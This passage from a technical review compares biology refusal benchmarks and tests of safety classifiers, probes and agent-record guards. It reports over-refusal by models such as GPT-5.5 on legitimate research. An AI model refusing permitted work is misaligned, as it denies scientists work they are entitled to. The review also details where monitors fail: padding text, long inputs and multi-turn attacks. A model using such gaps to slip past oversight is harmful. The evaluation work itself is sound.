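These figures may be slightly low because about 10% of the 5,136 runs produced no usable record, and the researchers counted those runs as not blocked. If about 10% of GPT-5.5's runs had no usable record, and refusals were as common in those runs as in the rest, its figure would rise from 44% to about 49%.

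The low refusal rates on BioSecBench's hazardous tasks are consistent with BioTIER's finding that the strictest models refuse about 95% of hazardous questions. BioTIER consists of direct questions about dangerous subjects, whereas BioSecBench tests whether a system can discover a danger that the user hasn't mentioned, which depends as much on technical skill as on policy.

Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks that have real research value but often sound risky, and they use the refusal rate on these tasks to measure strictness. The 7% to 74% range therefore doesn't estimate how often biologists in general get refusals. A laboratory working on yeast or crop genetics would probably get fewer.

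### Following GPT-5.5 through the three tests

| | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless items | 144 questions, mostly conceptual | 47 protein-design prompts | 61 research tasks, mostly with files |
| GPT-5.5's refusals | About 2% or fewer | 57.9% | About 44% |
| When tested | May 11 and July 2, 2026 | May 2026 | Before July 2026 publication |
| How the model ran | Single question, highest reasoning setting | Single question through an intermediary | As an agent in a harness |

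Timing explains little of the gap between the first two results. Both teams tested GPT-5.5 in May, and its score on BioTIER's benign questions was almost the same in July. The model became more willing to answer hazardous questions between May and July, so the BioSecBench result could depend more on the test date, which the paper doesn't report.

Differences in scoring probably don't explain the gap either. BioTIER counts vague and empty replies as refusals, while RefusalBench leaves empty replies out of its strict rate and BioSecBench counts missing runs as not blocked. Applying BioTIER's rules to the other two would tend to raise GPT-5.5's refusal rates on them and widen the gap.

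For other models, the scoring method can greatly change the measured refusal rate. In a follow-up check by Weidener and colleagues, one of the judge models failed to classify many long technical answers. Without a system prompt, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% when those failures were counted as refusals and 15.0% when they were excluded. The team noticed the problem by reading the answers and reported the lower figure.

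The way the models were accessed is harder to rule out as an explanation for the different results. Weidener and colleagues used Anthropic's interface for Claude and two intermediary services for the other models. An intermediary can add its own filter or change the settings, and the results for Kimi K2.6 suggest that this may have happened. Kimi refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, but in June it answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's benign questions and refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous ones. Kimi may be extremely sensitive to protein design in particular, but it is at least as likely that the two teams tested different systems under the same name.

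Wintermute and colleagues provide some independent confirmation for GPT-5.5. They also found a high refusal rate, 44%, using different tasks and running the model in a harness. The intermediary might have inflated the 57.9% refusal rate, but it can't have caused the rate they found.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, may also affect the results. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternatives on five models. Results for two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those for the other three changed by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one alternative told the model to refuse when in doubt. GPT-5.5 wasn't among the five. The main test used a neutral instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant, which seems unlikely to cause many refusals.

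One of those alternatives said that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. With it, Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the benign prompts in the sample, up from 41.7%. The confidence intervals overlap, contrary to the paper's claim, and the sample had only 12 benign prompts. The direction of the change still matches Campbell and colleagues' finding that models refused cybersecurity requests more often when the requests included a claim of authorisation.

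That leaves topic and level of detail as possible explanations. BioTIER's benign set covers 24 topics with six prompts each, and one of those topics is protein engineering. If GPT-5.5 had refused 57.9% of those six prompts and answered all the others, it would still have scored about 97.6%. A near-perfect average on BioTIER therefore can't rule out frequent refusals in protein engineering. Claude's results hint that topic matters. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six protein engineering prompts and Opus 4.7 refused two, well above their refusal rates for benign biology away from the risk boundary.

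Topic alone doesn't explain the results, because BioSecBench's routine tasks also cover microbiology, immunology, plant biology and other subjects. BioTIER gives some evidence that concreteness matters too. Marshall and colleagues analysed which prompts each model refused and found that, after overall strictness, the models differed mainly in whether they also refused conceptual questions or concentrated on practical ones. This difference correlated with how conceptual or practical a prompt was (0.36), but hardly with its amount of detail (−0.09) or length (0.01). Anthropic's models were at the conceptual end of the range and recent OpenAI models at the practical end. A model that refuses mainly practical requests would do very well on BioTIER's benign set and badly on the other two benchmarks, as GPT-5.5 did.

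Attached data doesn't seem to be necessary for a refusal, since GPT-5.5 refused more often in RefusalBench, which has no files, than in BioSecBench, which has many. Concrete requests don't cause refusals in every system either, as 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or fewer of RefusalBench's benign prompts.

GPT-5.5's refusals in RefusalBench also didn't consistently increase with how dangerous the work looked. It refused 97% of the prompts that asked for bioinformatics scripts, which the designers had included as a control and expected almost every model to answer. It refused 57% of those about predicting a protein's structure. Without the scripting prompts, its refusal rate on the benign tier would still be about 53%, so they don't account for the high total. It also refused fewer borderline prompts than benign ones.

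GPT-5.5's safeguards most likely treated practical biology much more strictly than conceptual biology, with the topic having some further effect. None of the three benchmarks can separate the effect of practical detail from that of topic, because none includes questions about the same harmless subject at several levels of detail.

The teams also have different interests. All five RefusalBench authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their paper is addressed to people who build automated protein-design systems. BioSecBench comes from two biotechnology companies, LatchBio and American Wetware. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes American Wetware's Patrick Boyle as saying of frontier AI that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Both company teams emphasise over-refusal, while SecureBio, which works to prevent biological misuse, emphasises dangerous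 answers. SecureBio received money from two philanthropic funders and several AI firms, and says that the funders had no role in the research.

A team's interests can influence which tasks it chooses and what it counts as an error, though none of this suggests that anyone invented results. RefusalBench is the easiest to check because its 141 main prompts, results and code are public. SecureBio shares BioTIER with approved evaluators, and only two example tasks from BioSecBench are public.

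### Do filters react to surface wording?

Wintermute and colleagues argue that provider filters respond to the surface text of a request rather than the underlying biology. Across their 16 configurations, refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks correlated at 0.91. They take this as evidence of "a single underlying trigger: surface text".

The correlation can't show that. Some providers are simply stricter than others, and a stricter filter refuses more of everything, whatever it reacts to. Suppose three companies use the same reasonably good filter. It gives each request a danger score, and hazardous requests score one standard deviation higher on average than harmless ones. The companies differ only in their thresholds:

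| Company | Harmless requests refused | Hazardous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 26% |
| Moderate | 20% | 56% |
| Strict | 50% | 84% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.98, even though the filter separates harmless from hazardous requests fairly well and every company refuses hazardous ones more often. Three companies that refused requests at random, each at its own rate, would produce a correlation of 1. The 16 configurations also aren't independent, since eight are Claude models and most models appear twice.

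Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. This is a better argument that the filters match words without understanding them, because strictness alone wouldn't produce that pattern, but it doesn't establish the claim. The experts chose routine tasks that were rich in alarming terms and wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious ones. Any filter that relies on the request's text will probably refuse the routine tasks more often in such a set. The result does show that the filters didn't find hazards that the text left out, which is a real weakness.

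As with Fable 5's biology block, a filter that reacts to the word "pathogen" is hard to distinguish from one that correctly applies a policy restricting the whole subject. Both would block the routine tasks in BioSecBench, and both are consistent with the finding that the gap between refusals of routine and hazardous tasks was wider for organisms that need stricter containment.

RefusalBench offers some evidence that the names of dangerous organisms aren't the only trigger for refusals. Its benign prompts name human proteins and no pathogens, but the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of those about structure prediction, 33.9% of those about designing binders and 83.6% of those about enzyme design. Before the test, Weidener and colleagues had ranked eight types of task by how directly someone could act on the answer, and the refusal rates roughly followed their ranking. The published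 rates give a rank correlation of 0.88, although the paper prints 0.976.

The team takes this as a sign of deliberate policy but admits it didn't test paraphrases or remove individual words. A filter could have learned to react to "enzyme" or "stability", just as another reacts to "virus". The target and its name also change together in each group of prompts, so comparing the tiers can't separate the effect of the word from that of the biology.

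LatchBio tested guard models more directly by running six open ones on 73 of the BioSecBench tasks, without any main model or other safeguards. It pasted the data files into the text so that the guards could read them. The routine tasks that the guards refused most often all named a disease or a well-known hazard. They included a diagnostic test for Ebola and a project to control malaria.

The guards often assigned categories that made no sense for the request. Qwen3Guard put the malaria project under sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 put the Ebola test under abuse of a code interpreter. Over three runs of each task, Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category to legitimate research 34 times and to hazardous tasks three times. The guards clearly had not identified what was dangerous about the requests they refused.

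That makes word association plausible for these models, but LatchBio presents it as speculation and omits an important comparison, the number of tasks with disease names that the guards allowed. Shieldstral, Mistral's new guard model, gave its highest danger score to a task that named *Salmonella*, but Llama Guard 4 classified the same task as safe. If a disease name were enough to get a task flagged, both models should have flagged it.

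The sample is also small, with 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks. A filter that guessed at random would quite often score as low as Shieldstral's AUC of 0.41, which LatchBio describes as ranking the tasks backwards. Llama Guard 4 did best, catching 76% of the hazardous tasks while refusing 55% of the routine ones. It was also the only one of the six filters whose standard categories explicitly mention biological weapons, so some of the others' failures are due to gaps in their policies. None of these results transfers directly to OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters, which are trained on different rules and used alongside other safeguards.

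The evidence shows that current filters depend heavily on what a request appears to be about, but it is still unclear whether they depend on particular words. Testing this would require changing the words while keeping the task the same, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues partly did this with general prompts, but no one has published such a test for biology.

### Letting models reason about the task

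If filters can't find a hazard in the data, a model that examines the task before deciding might do better. To test this, Wintermute and colleagues ran BioSecBench a second way, asking the agent to judge whether a task should be accepted, and to say what risk it saw, before starting work.

GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks in this version, compared with 13% when they received only the task. The researchers call the result preliminary because provider filters blocked so many runs that few of the models' own decisions remained. With three attempts at each of 46 tasks, the improvement is two to nine runs out of 138. It may be somewhat understated, since a refusal in this version counted only if the agent also named a risk that the human reviewers had listed.

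Asking for a judgement also made GPT-5.5 reject more legitimate work. The provider's filter again blocked 40% of routine tasks, but the model's own refusals rose from 4% to 20%. Among the tasks that got past the filter, it rejected about a third, compared with 7% when it only had to do the work. The question may have caused some of this, because it raised the possibility of a biosecurity concern. The increase in rejected routine tasks was far larger than the increase in detected hazards.

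LatchBio saw something similar in gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that writes out its reasoning. The model wrote more when it refused a task, whether or not the refusal was correct. On hazardous tasks, its correct refusals had a median of 343 words of reasoning, compared with 141 for its mistakes. On routine tasks, its mistaken refusals had a median of 321 words, compared with 202 for its correct verdicts.

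LatchBio later tested a newer model, Grok 4.6, and found that it was the only one to refuse more than half of the hazardous tasks and also answer more than half of the routine ones, whichever harness it ran in. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself, after it had reasoned about the purpose of the experiment. LatchBio found no mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks.

LatchBio's post gives no exact rates, and a system that refused half of all tasks at random would score about 50% on both measures. But none of the other models LatchBio tested had done even that well, and Grok 4.6 did so without the trade-off that GPT-5.5 showed. The result applies only to the version of Grok 4.6 that xAI was serving at the time of the test. Earlier versions with the same name had done significantly worse.

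## Tests with long documents, retrieved text and agent work

Most tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal came with data files, but nobody ran the same tasks without them, so the results can't show how the files affected the verdicts. A tester can check for such an effect by sending a classifier the same request twice, once alone and once with harmless material around it. The added material doesn't make the request more dangerous, so the verdict should stay the same.

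### Adding encyclopedia text to a request

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a service searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the user's question. A company might use it to let a chatbot answer from its manuals or case files.

The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks and used a keyword search to find five Wikipedia passages for each. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general-purpose open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guard models. Each of the five models classified every query with and without the passages.

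The main measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of items where } g(x) \neq g(x^{+})}{\text{number of items}}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the verdict on the query alone and $g(x^{+})$ is the verdict on the same query with the passages added.

As input classifiers, the five models changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the queries, with a range of 3% to 24%. Every query was harmful, so any change from unsafe to safe was a mistake. On average, these mistakes made up 72% of the changes, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

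Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that rise. It had the highest flip rate, 24%, and about 90% of its flips were from right to wrong, so its miss rate rose by roughly 19 points (24% × (0.9 − 0.1)). The average rise for the other four must have been about 4 points.

To test output classifiers, the researchers collected 54,179 answers from eight language models. Each guard model classified the same answer twice, once with the passages beside the question and once without them. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model on inputs but the least stable on outputs, so a good result in one role doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

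The researchers read 150 of the output flips and judged that 64% went from right to wrong. They conclude that the added text often made guard models miss harmful answers they had caught before. But some of the mistakes were new false alarms. The researchers also checked 50 flips on answers to harmless queries. Of the 200 flips in total, 127 went from right to wrong but only 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so at least 20 of the mistakes were harmless answers that the guard models had newly flagged.

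### What a flip rate leaves out

You can measure a flip rate without labels because it compares the classifier's verdicts with each other. This is useful in specialised fields, where experts may disagree about the right label. A hospital could measure the flip rate on its own requests without asking anyone to judge them.

Without labels, a flip rate can't show how often a classifier is wrong. A classifier that allows everything has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that wrongly blocks a microbiologist's question both with and without the laboratory data. The rate also can't show whether a flip corrected a mistake or caused one.

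When She and colleagues repeated the input test with 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks designed to measure over-refusal, the average flip rate was about 14%. This time, two-thirds of the flips were corrections, and the false positive rate fell. The encyclopedia text seems to have pushed the guard models towards "safe" whatever the query, much as a higher threshold would. But a higher threshold can't fully explain the results, because it would never make a guard flag a query it had previously allowed, which happened in a third of the flips.

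The comparison also assumes that the added material doesn't change the correct verdict. This is reasonable for harmless encyclopedia passages and general-purpose guard models, which are all the study covers, but it is often wrong in professional work. For example, "Why did this step fail?" could be harmless with one protocol attached and dangerous with another, so the classifier's verdict should change. For such requests, the tester needs an expert label for each version.

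### Is length the problem?

A single passage caused most of the flips, and going from one passage to ten added few more. She and colleagues conclude that length alone was probably not the main cause. However, the extra passages changed the direction of the flips. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage, when the two directions nearly cancelled out, to 95% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50% to 75%. More text therefore increased these two models' miss rates by more than the flip rates suggest.

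The relevance of the passages had a modest effect that varied between models. Replacing relevant passages with random ones lowered the input flip rate for three guard models and raised it for the other two. A second search method produced fewer flips, but still a substantial number.

Ten passages come to only about 2,000 words, which is shorter than many contracts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models and settings on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. Average recall on harmful text fell by about 50 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while accuracy on harmless text barely changed. In a control where harmful text made up the whole input at every length, recall fell by only 18 points. Most of the loss therefore came from harmful text being a smaller share of the longer inputs.

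This is compatible with the result from She and colleagues, because even one passage is much longer than a typical question. Chen and colleagues built their samples artificially, but recall also fell when the surrounding text was real conversation or code. Recall fell much less for some guard models than for others. It fell by only 15 points for gpt-oss-safeguard, for example.

Some failures on long inputs have simpler causes. On the longest inputs, WildGuard returned no usable verdict about 40% of the time. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tested a guard with a 256-token input limit on whether answers matched their source passages. In every input longer than 1,000 tokens, the limit cut off the question and answer it was supposed to judge. A buyer should therefore ask how much of an input the classifier reads and what the service does when it gets no verdict.

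She and her colleagues tried two general remedies. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs. Telling the guard models to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips in several cases, but it raised the share of right-to-wrong flips for four of the five input classifiers. That instruction would also be a poor choice for a laboratory, because the hazard may be in the attached data.

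### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted their cyberattack probes to work on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Their long test inputs combined a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

They trained most of their probes without long inputs and tested them on nine sets of prompts. Four sets were harmless: ordinary short prompts, short security questions, security conversations with several turns, and long coding requests. The other five contained short attacks, long attacks, attacks that developed over several turns, known jailbreaks and newly generated jailbreaks. Each test set differed from the training data. For example, the ordinary prompts in the training and test sets came from different Google products.

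The table gives results for six probes and one prompted language model.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long requests flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
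| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful passage in a small part of a long input hardly affects the result. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still takes an average. According to the paper, attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but in its own results they had no false positives and missed 87.9% of attacks.

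The MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\, v_h^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations at token $j$. The probe has $H$ sets of learned weights, $v_1$ to $v_H$. Each set contributes only the highest score it gives to any token, so harmless text can no longer dilute a high score. But a longer input has more tokens that might score highly by chance. A larger version of the MultiMax probe flagged 82% of the harmless long requests.

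The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest, so a single odd token matters less. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at some that resembled MultiMax.

Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. The new designs performed about as well overall without that expense.

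They helped much less with conversations. Even the rolling-window probe, which the team selected for further experiments, missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the published training mix are multi-turn attacks. No classifier was best on every test set, and all missed some known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that classifiers need varied training data as well as a good design to be broadly reliable.

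The results on harmless security questions matter most to professionals. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of the security questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. On harmless multi-turn security conversations, the probe flagged 11.5% and Flash 19.7%, although the published percentages imply that there were only 61 conversations. The researchers deliberately gave errors on security questions little weight when setting thresholds, because they considered occasional mistakes on them acceptable.

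Their cascade sends a request to a language model only if the probe's score falls between two thresholds. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, because the probe correctly classified some requests that Flash misclassified. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro worked less well than Flash as the second stage at every level of cost.

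Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study covered only inputs, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect harm that first appears partway through an answer.

### Records of agent work

The record of an agent's work contains the user's request, the tool calls (instructions to programs, such as a command to edit a file), the programs' output and the final answer. Most guard models learned from prompts and answers, so a record like this is a new type of input for them.

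In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how well guard models transfer to agent records, using *ATBench* (2026), where the model gives one verdict on each completed record. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had F1 scores between 66 and 86 on eight tests with prompts or answers, but only 9.8 on the agent records, where Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3.

Some of this drop probably occurs because content rules written for chatbots may not cover the damage an agent can do by acting without approval or giving a tool the wrong instructions. The labels can also depend on how the agent responded to a request. The evaluation instructions in *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduced a guard model for agent records, count a record as safe if the agent refused a malicious request, so a guard that flagged the request would be marked wrong.

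Pham and colleagues tried to improve transfer between formats by training a guard model on several versions of the same case. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, records of one agent and records of several agents working together. They then trained the small Qwen3Guard model to classify each version and to represent versions of the same case similarly. Its F1 on the agent records rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while its average on prompts and answers barely changed. When they trained it only to classify, its F1 on the agent records reached 42.6.

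The improvement is large, but the final score may not be good. *ATBench* pairs safe records with unsafe ones. If half of the test records were unsafe, a system that flagged every record would score about 67. The paper doesn't report the recall or false positive rate needed to judge whether the score is good.

The training data also included artificial agent records, so the test involved a familiar type of input in a new format. Pham and colleagues distinguish this from tests with an entirely new type of input, a new policy or new subject matter. They also tested new policies but make no claim about new subjects, so a biologist can't tell from their results whether the guard would work on biology.

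UniGuard's confidence also became more reliable. Its calibration error was at most 10 points on three unfamiliar tests, while every existing public guard model that the team tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of them. When the researchers omitted the calibration part of the training, a threshold meant to automatically settle at least 80% of cases settled only 34% to 42% on the unfamiliar tests. In a two-stage service, most of the agent's work would then have gone to the expensive second stage.

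In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) give enough figures to calculate both kinds of error. They ran tasks from AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful computer use, with several agents and gave the records of those runs to different classifiers. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the published accuracy and recall imply that 195 of the 263 records were unsafe and 68 were safe.

| Classifier | Unsafe records caught | Safe records flagged |
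|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 6% |
| AgentDoG (Qwen2.5-7B) | 61% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 85% | 57% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B after BraveGuard training | 91% | 38% |

Training on agent records clearly helped Qwen3Guard-8B, raising its Youden's J from about zero to 0.53, compared with 0.38 for AgentDoG and 0.28 for GPT-5.4. But Feng and colleagues emphasise accuracy, recall and F1, which don't show that their trained guard flagged 26 of the 68 safe records (38%). Those records probably come mostly from harmful tasks that the agent refused or failed to complete, so 38% isn't an estimate of how often the guard would interrupt ordinary work. A company that wants to use agents for its own engineering would need to test the guard separately on harmless tasks.

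The format of the record may matter too. On a 500-record version of *ATBench*, the BraveGuard-trained model scored slightly below AgentDoG. Feng and colleagues attribute this to AgentDoG's training on records in that format. Evidence from systems in use is still limited. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) extends probes to agents but leaves open whether they transfer to other deployed systems, and its labels come from a language model.

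### Choosing the unit of review

A classifier can judge one message or tool call, a whole conversation or agent record, or all the activity on an account. Its test score on one of these units is a poor guide to its score on the others. *StepGuard* (2026) found that a version of AgentDoG was better than its starting model at judging complete records but worse at judging single steps.

A provider can prevent an agent's action only if the classifier checks it beforehand. The system in *ToolSafe* (2026) checks each planned tool call, together with the earlier steps, before the call runs. A classifier that reviews the completed record can use more evidence, but by then the action has already happened.

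False positive rates are hard to compare when the units differ. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share $F$ of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in $n$ messages is

$$1-(1-F)^n$$

If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, about 40% of harmless 50-message sessions would contain at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a session usually stays on one subject. Fewer sessions would then contain a block, but those that did would tend to have several. A specialist who works on a sensitive subject all day could be interrupted repeatedly even if the average rate is low.

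Harm spread over many requests may be invisible in any one of them, so *Magnet* (2026) proposes reviewing a user's sessions together. But this doesn't always catch more. In one set of 26 harmful scenarios in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a reviewer that read each session separately caught 14, and one that read all the sessions together caught 13. The combined review found five scenarios that the separate reviews missed, but missed six that they caught. Using both would have caught 19, but a provider that acted on either verdict would also get the false alarms from both.

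## Drawing a test sample that resembles specialised use

Once a tester has chosen a unit of review, such as a message or a whole session, the next job is to collect examples that resemble what the classifier will receive in use. Public benchmarks rarely match one buyer's traffic, so a hospital that wants to know how a classifier will treat its laboratory staff usually has to build its own sample. The work has six steps:

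1. Describe the expected users and their tasks.
2. Divide the requests into groups, called strata, by field and level of detail.
3. Choose sources for the test requests.
4. Label each request.
5. Weight each stratum's result by its share of real traffic.
6. Report error rates for every stratum as well as the total.

### What official guidance covers

Government institutes and policy researchers have published advice on testing safeguards, mostly about what developers should document and report. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind, and which safeguards they plan to use. Developers should then gather evidence that the safeguards work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties either to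 collect some of the evidence or to assess it.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is more directly useful to a specialised buyer. It recommends that companies report results for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major deployment configuration, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. A hospital should therefore test through its own account and application, using its usual instructions and file formats.

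Other guidance leaves this area out or is still in draft. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on evaluations hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests, from its scope. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to check their misuse detection systems periodically and warns that test results may not generalise to real situations.

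A sample of ordinary specialist requests measures how the system treats its intended users, but it provides very little evidence about how well the safeguards withstand a determined attacker. For that, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe how a developer could have testers attack its safeguards, estimate how much effort it takes to evade them, and use that estimate in a model of the remaining risk.

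### Describing the users and dividing their requests

Suppose a hospital network's staff send 5 million requests a year. About 98% are general, such as letters, rotas and everyday clinical questions. Another 1.9% come from laboratory staff interpreting microbiology results, and 0.1% come from researchers who study pathogens and attach their data. A tester should ask people in each group what they did with the system last week and which files they attached. The tester should also ask which requests they have stopped sending because they never work, since the logs won't contain those.

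These three groups differ in both field and level of detail. A tester could instead split every field by all four features of detail (vocabulary, concreteness, attachments and length), but five fields and four yes-or-no features make 80 strata, which would require 8,000 labels at 100 requests per stratum. Starting with a few broad levels of detail and splitting a stratum further only if its results look uneven is usually better.

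Marshall and colleagues developed a workable way to assign the levels for BioTIER. They had language models score every prompt on a five-level scale for detail, from a vague request to an in-depth description of quantitative methods or data. They repeated the scoring three times and averaged the results. An average below 2 counted as low, 2 to 3.5 as medium, and above 3.5 as high. They scored practicality separately, which matters because a request can be very detailed and still purely conceptual. A tester who uses this method should have a specialist check some of the scores, since a language model may mistake unfamiliar vocabulary for detail.

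It also helps to record more tags than the first analysis needs, so that a buyer can regroup the results later without relabelling everything. Wintermute and colleagues tagged their research tasks by biosafety level, type of biological agent, kind of request and technical field.

Testers shouldn't use the classifier under test to select the sample. If a provider uses its own biology filter to find biology requests, the sample will leave out every biology request that the filter missed. The measured miss rate would then be lower than the real one.

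### Where the requests can come from

Each source has a different weakness, and the ratings below are rough.

| Source | Realism | Privacy risk | Cost | Label quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | High for current users | High | Cheap to collect, expensive to label | Purpose often unclear |
| Logs from sanctioned events | High, but for a narrow setting | Moderate | Low if the event already keeps logs | Purpose usually clear |
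| Tasks adapted from published research | Real problems in rewritten form | Low | High | Good evidence of scientific value |
| Expert-written prompts | Depends on the experts | Low | High | Good if others review them |
| Synthetic prompts | Often low | Very low | Low | Doubtful without expert checks |

Production traffic is the only source that shows how often each kind of request occurs, so it should supply the weights even if the test prompts come from elsewhere. Software can count requests by subject and return only totals, so nobody has to read them. The choice of traffic matters, because a provider's worldwide mix of requests may be very different from one hospital's.

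Reading the requests is much more sensitive. The WildChat collection addressed this by offering people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for consent to use their data (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*). That exchange is fair for a member of the public asking for a poem, but a doctor can't consent on a patient's behalf, and a drug company won't disclose an unpublished compound. Collections like this therefore probably contain few of the requests that a specialised buyer cares about.

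For misuse monitoring, NIST suggests automated scanning first, with people reading only what the scan flags, partly to improve privacy. Anthropic also limits what reviewers see by summarising conversations and then analysing the summaries. Summaries can show which tasks people bring, but they can't serve as test items because they lack the wording, files and length that might have triggered the classifier.

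The simpler option for a hospital is to keep the sample on its own systems and use staff who already have permission to read it. If it must remove patients' names, it should replace them with invented ones, because a record full of blank markers is unusual and the classifier might react to the blanks.

Logs from sanctioned events avoid some of these problems. The cyber defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied produced requests in eight categories of defensive work, including incident response and firewall configuration, all written during an attack. The event's rules also provided good evidence of the requests' purpose, which is seldom available for ordinary traffic. But each conversation in the dataset had only one turn, and students under time pressure may not write like a bank's security team. Since all the work was authorised, the logs can be used to measure how often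 a system hinders defenders, but not its miss rate.

Published research gives a different kind of support for a label. Each routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal cites a published study to which the task would have been relevant. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a system that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals that published the work. They don't claim the tasks are perfectly safe, and some published research is dual-use. A paper also describes its problem after the researchers have solved it, while a scientist who needs help may send half a protocol and a confused question.

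Experts can write requests on subjects that a small log of real requests would miss. BioTIER's writers varied the directness, length, tone and framing of their prompts. The team then looked for gaps in coverage and wrote a second batch to fill them. This makes a test set broad, but it gives rare subjects as many prompts as common ones, so the unweighted average doesn't estimate the error rate on real traffic.

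Synthetic prompts are the cheapest way to fill a gap, but they carry the stylistic cues already seen in ExpGuard and BELLS-O. A tester can reduce the effect of these cues by having specialists rewrite the prompts and by reporting their results separately. If a classifier does much better on synthetic items than on real ones in the same stratum, the synthetic items are probably too easy. The hospital would do best to use real requests wherever it can get permission, and expert-written ones where its log has few examples.

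### Labelling the sample

Two people who know the field should label each request independently, without seeing the classifier's output. They need the attached files and a description of the user group. They should record separately whether the provider's policy allows the request and whether the hospital needs it answered. If the policy forbids a request that the hospital needs answered, the hospital has reason to negotiate with the provider or choose another product.

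Disputed requests should stay in the sample with their own label. Suppose a classifier blocks 267 of the 667 requests in a stratum. Reviewers disagree about 60 of the blocked requests and agree that the other 607 requests in the stratum should be allowed. If the 60 count as allowed, the false positive rate is 267 out of 667, or 40%. If they count as disallowed, it is 207 out of 607, or 34%. Publishing both figures is more honest than choosing one, and the gap shows how much the rate depends on the reviewers' judgement.

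### How many requests to take from each stratum

In this example, the hospital's classifier has the following actual false positive rates, which the tester doesn't know. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the requests are ones that should be allowed.

| | General | Laboratory | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
| Requests per year | 4,900,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
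| Wrongful blocks per year | 4,900 | 4,750 | 2,000 |
| Proportional sample of 2,000 | 1,960 | 38 | 2 |
| Equal allocation of 2,000 | about 667 | about 667 | about 667 |

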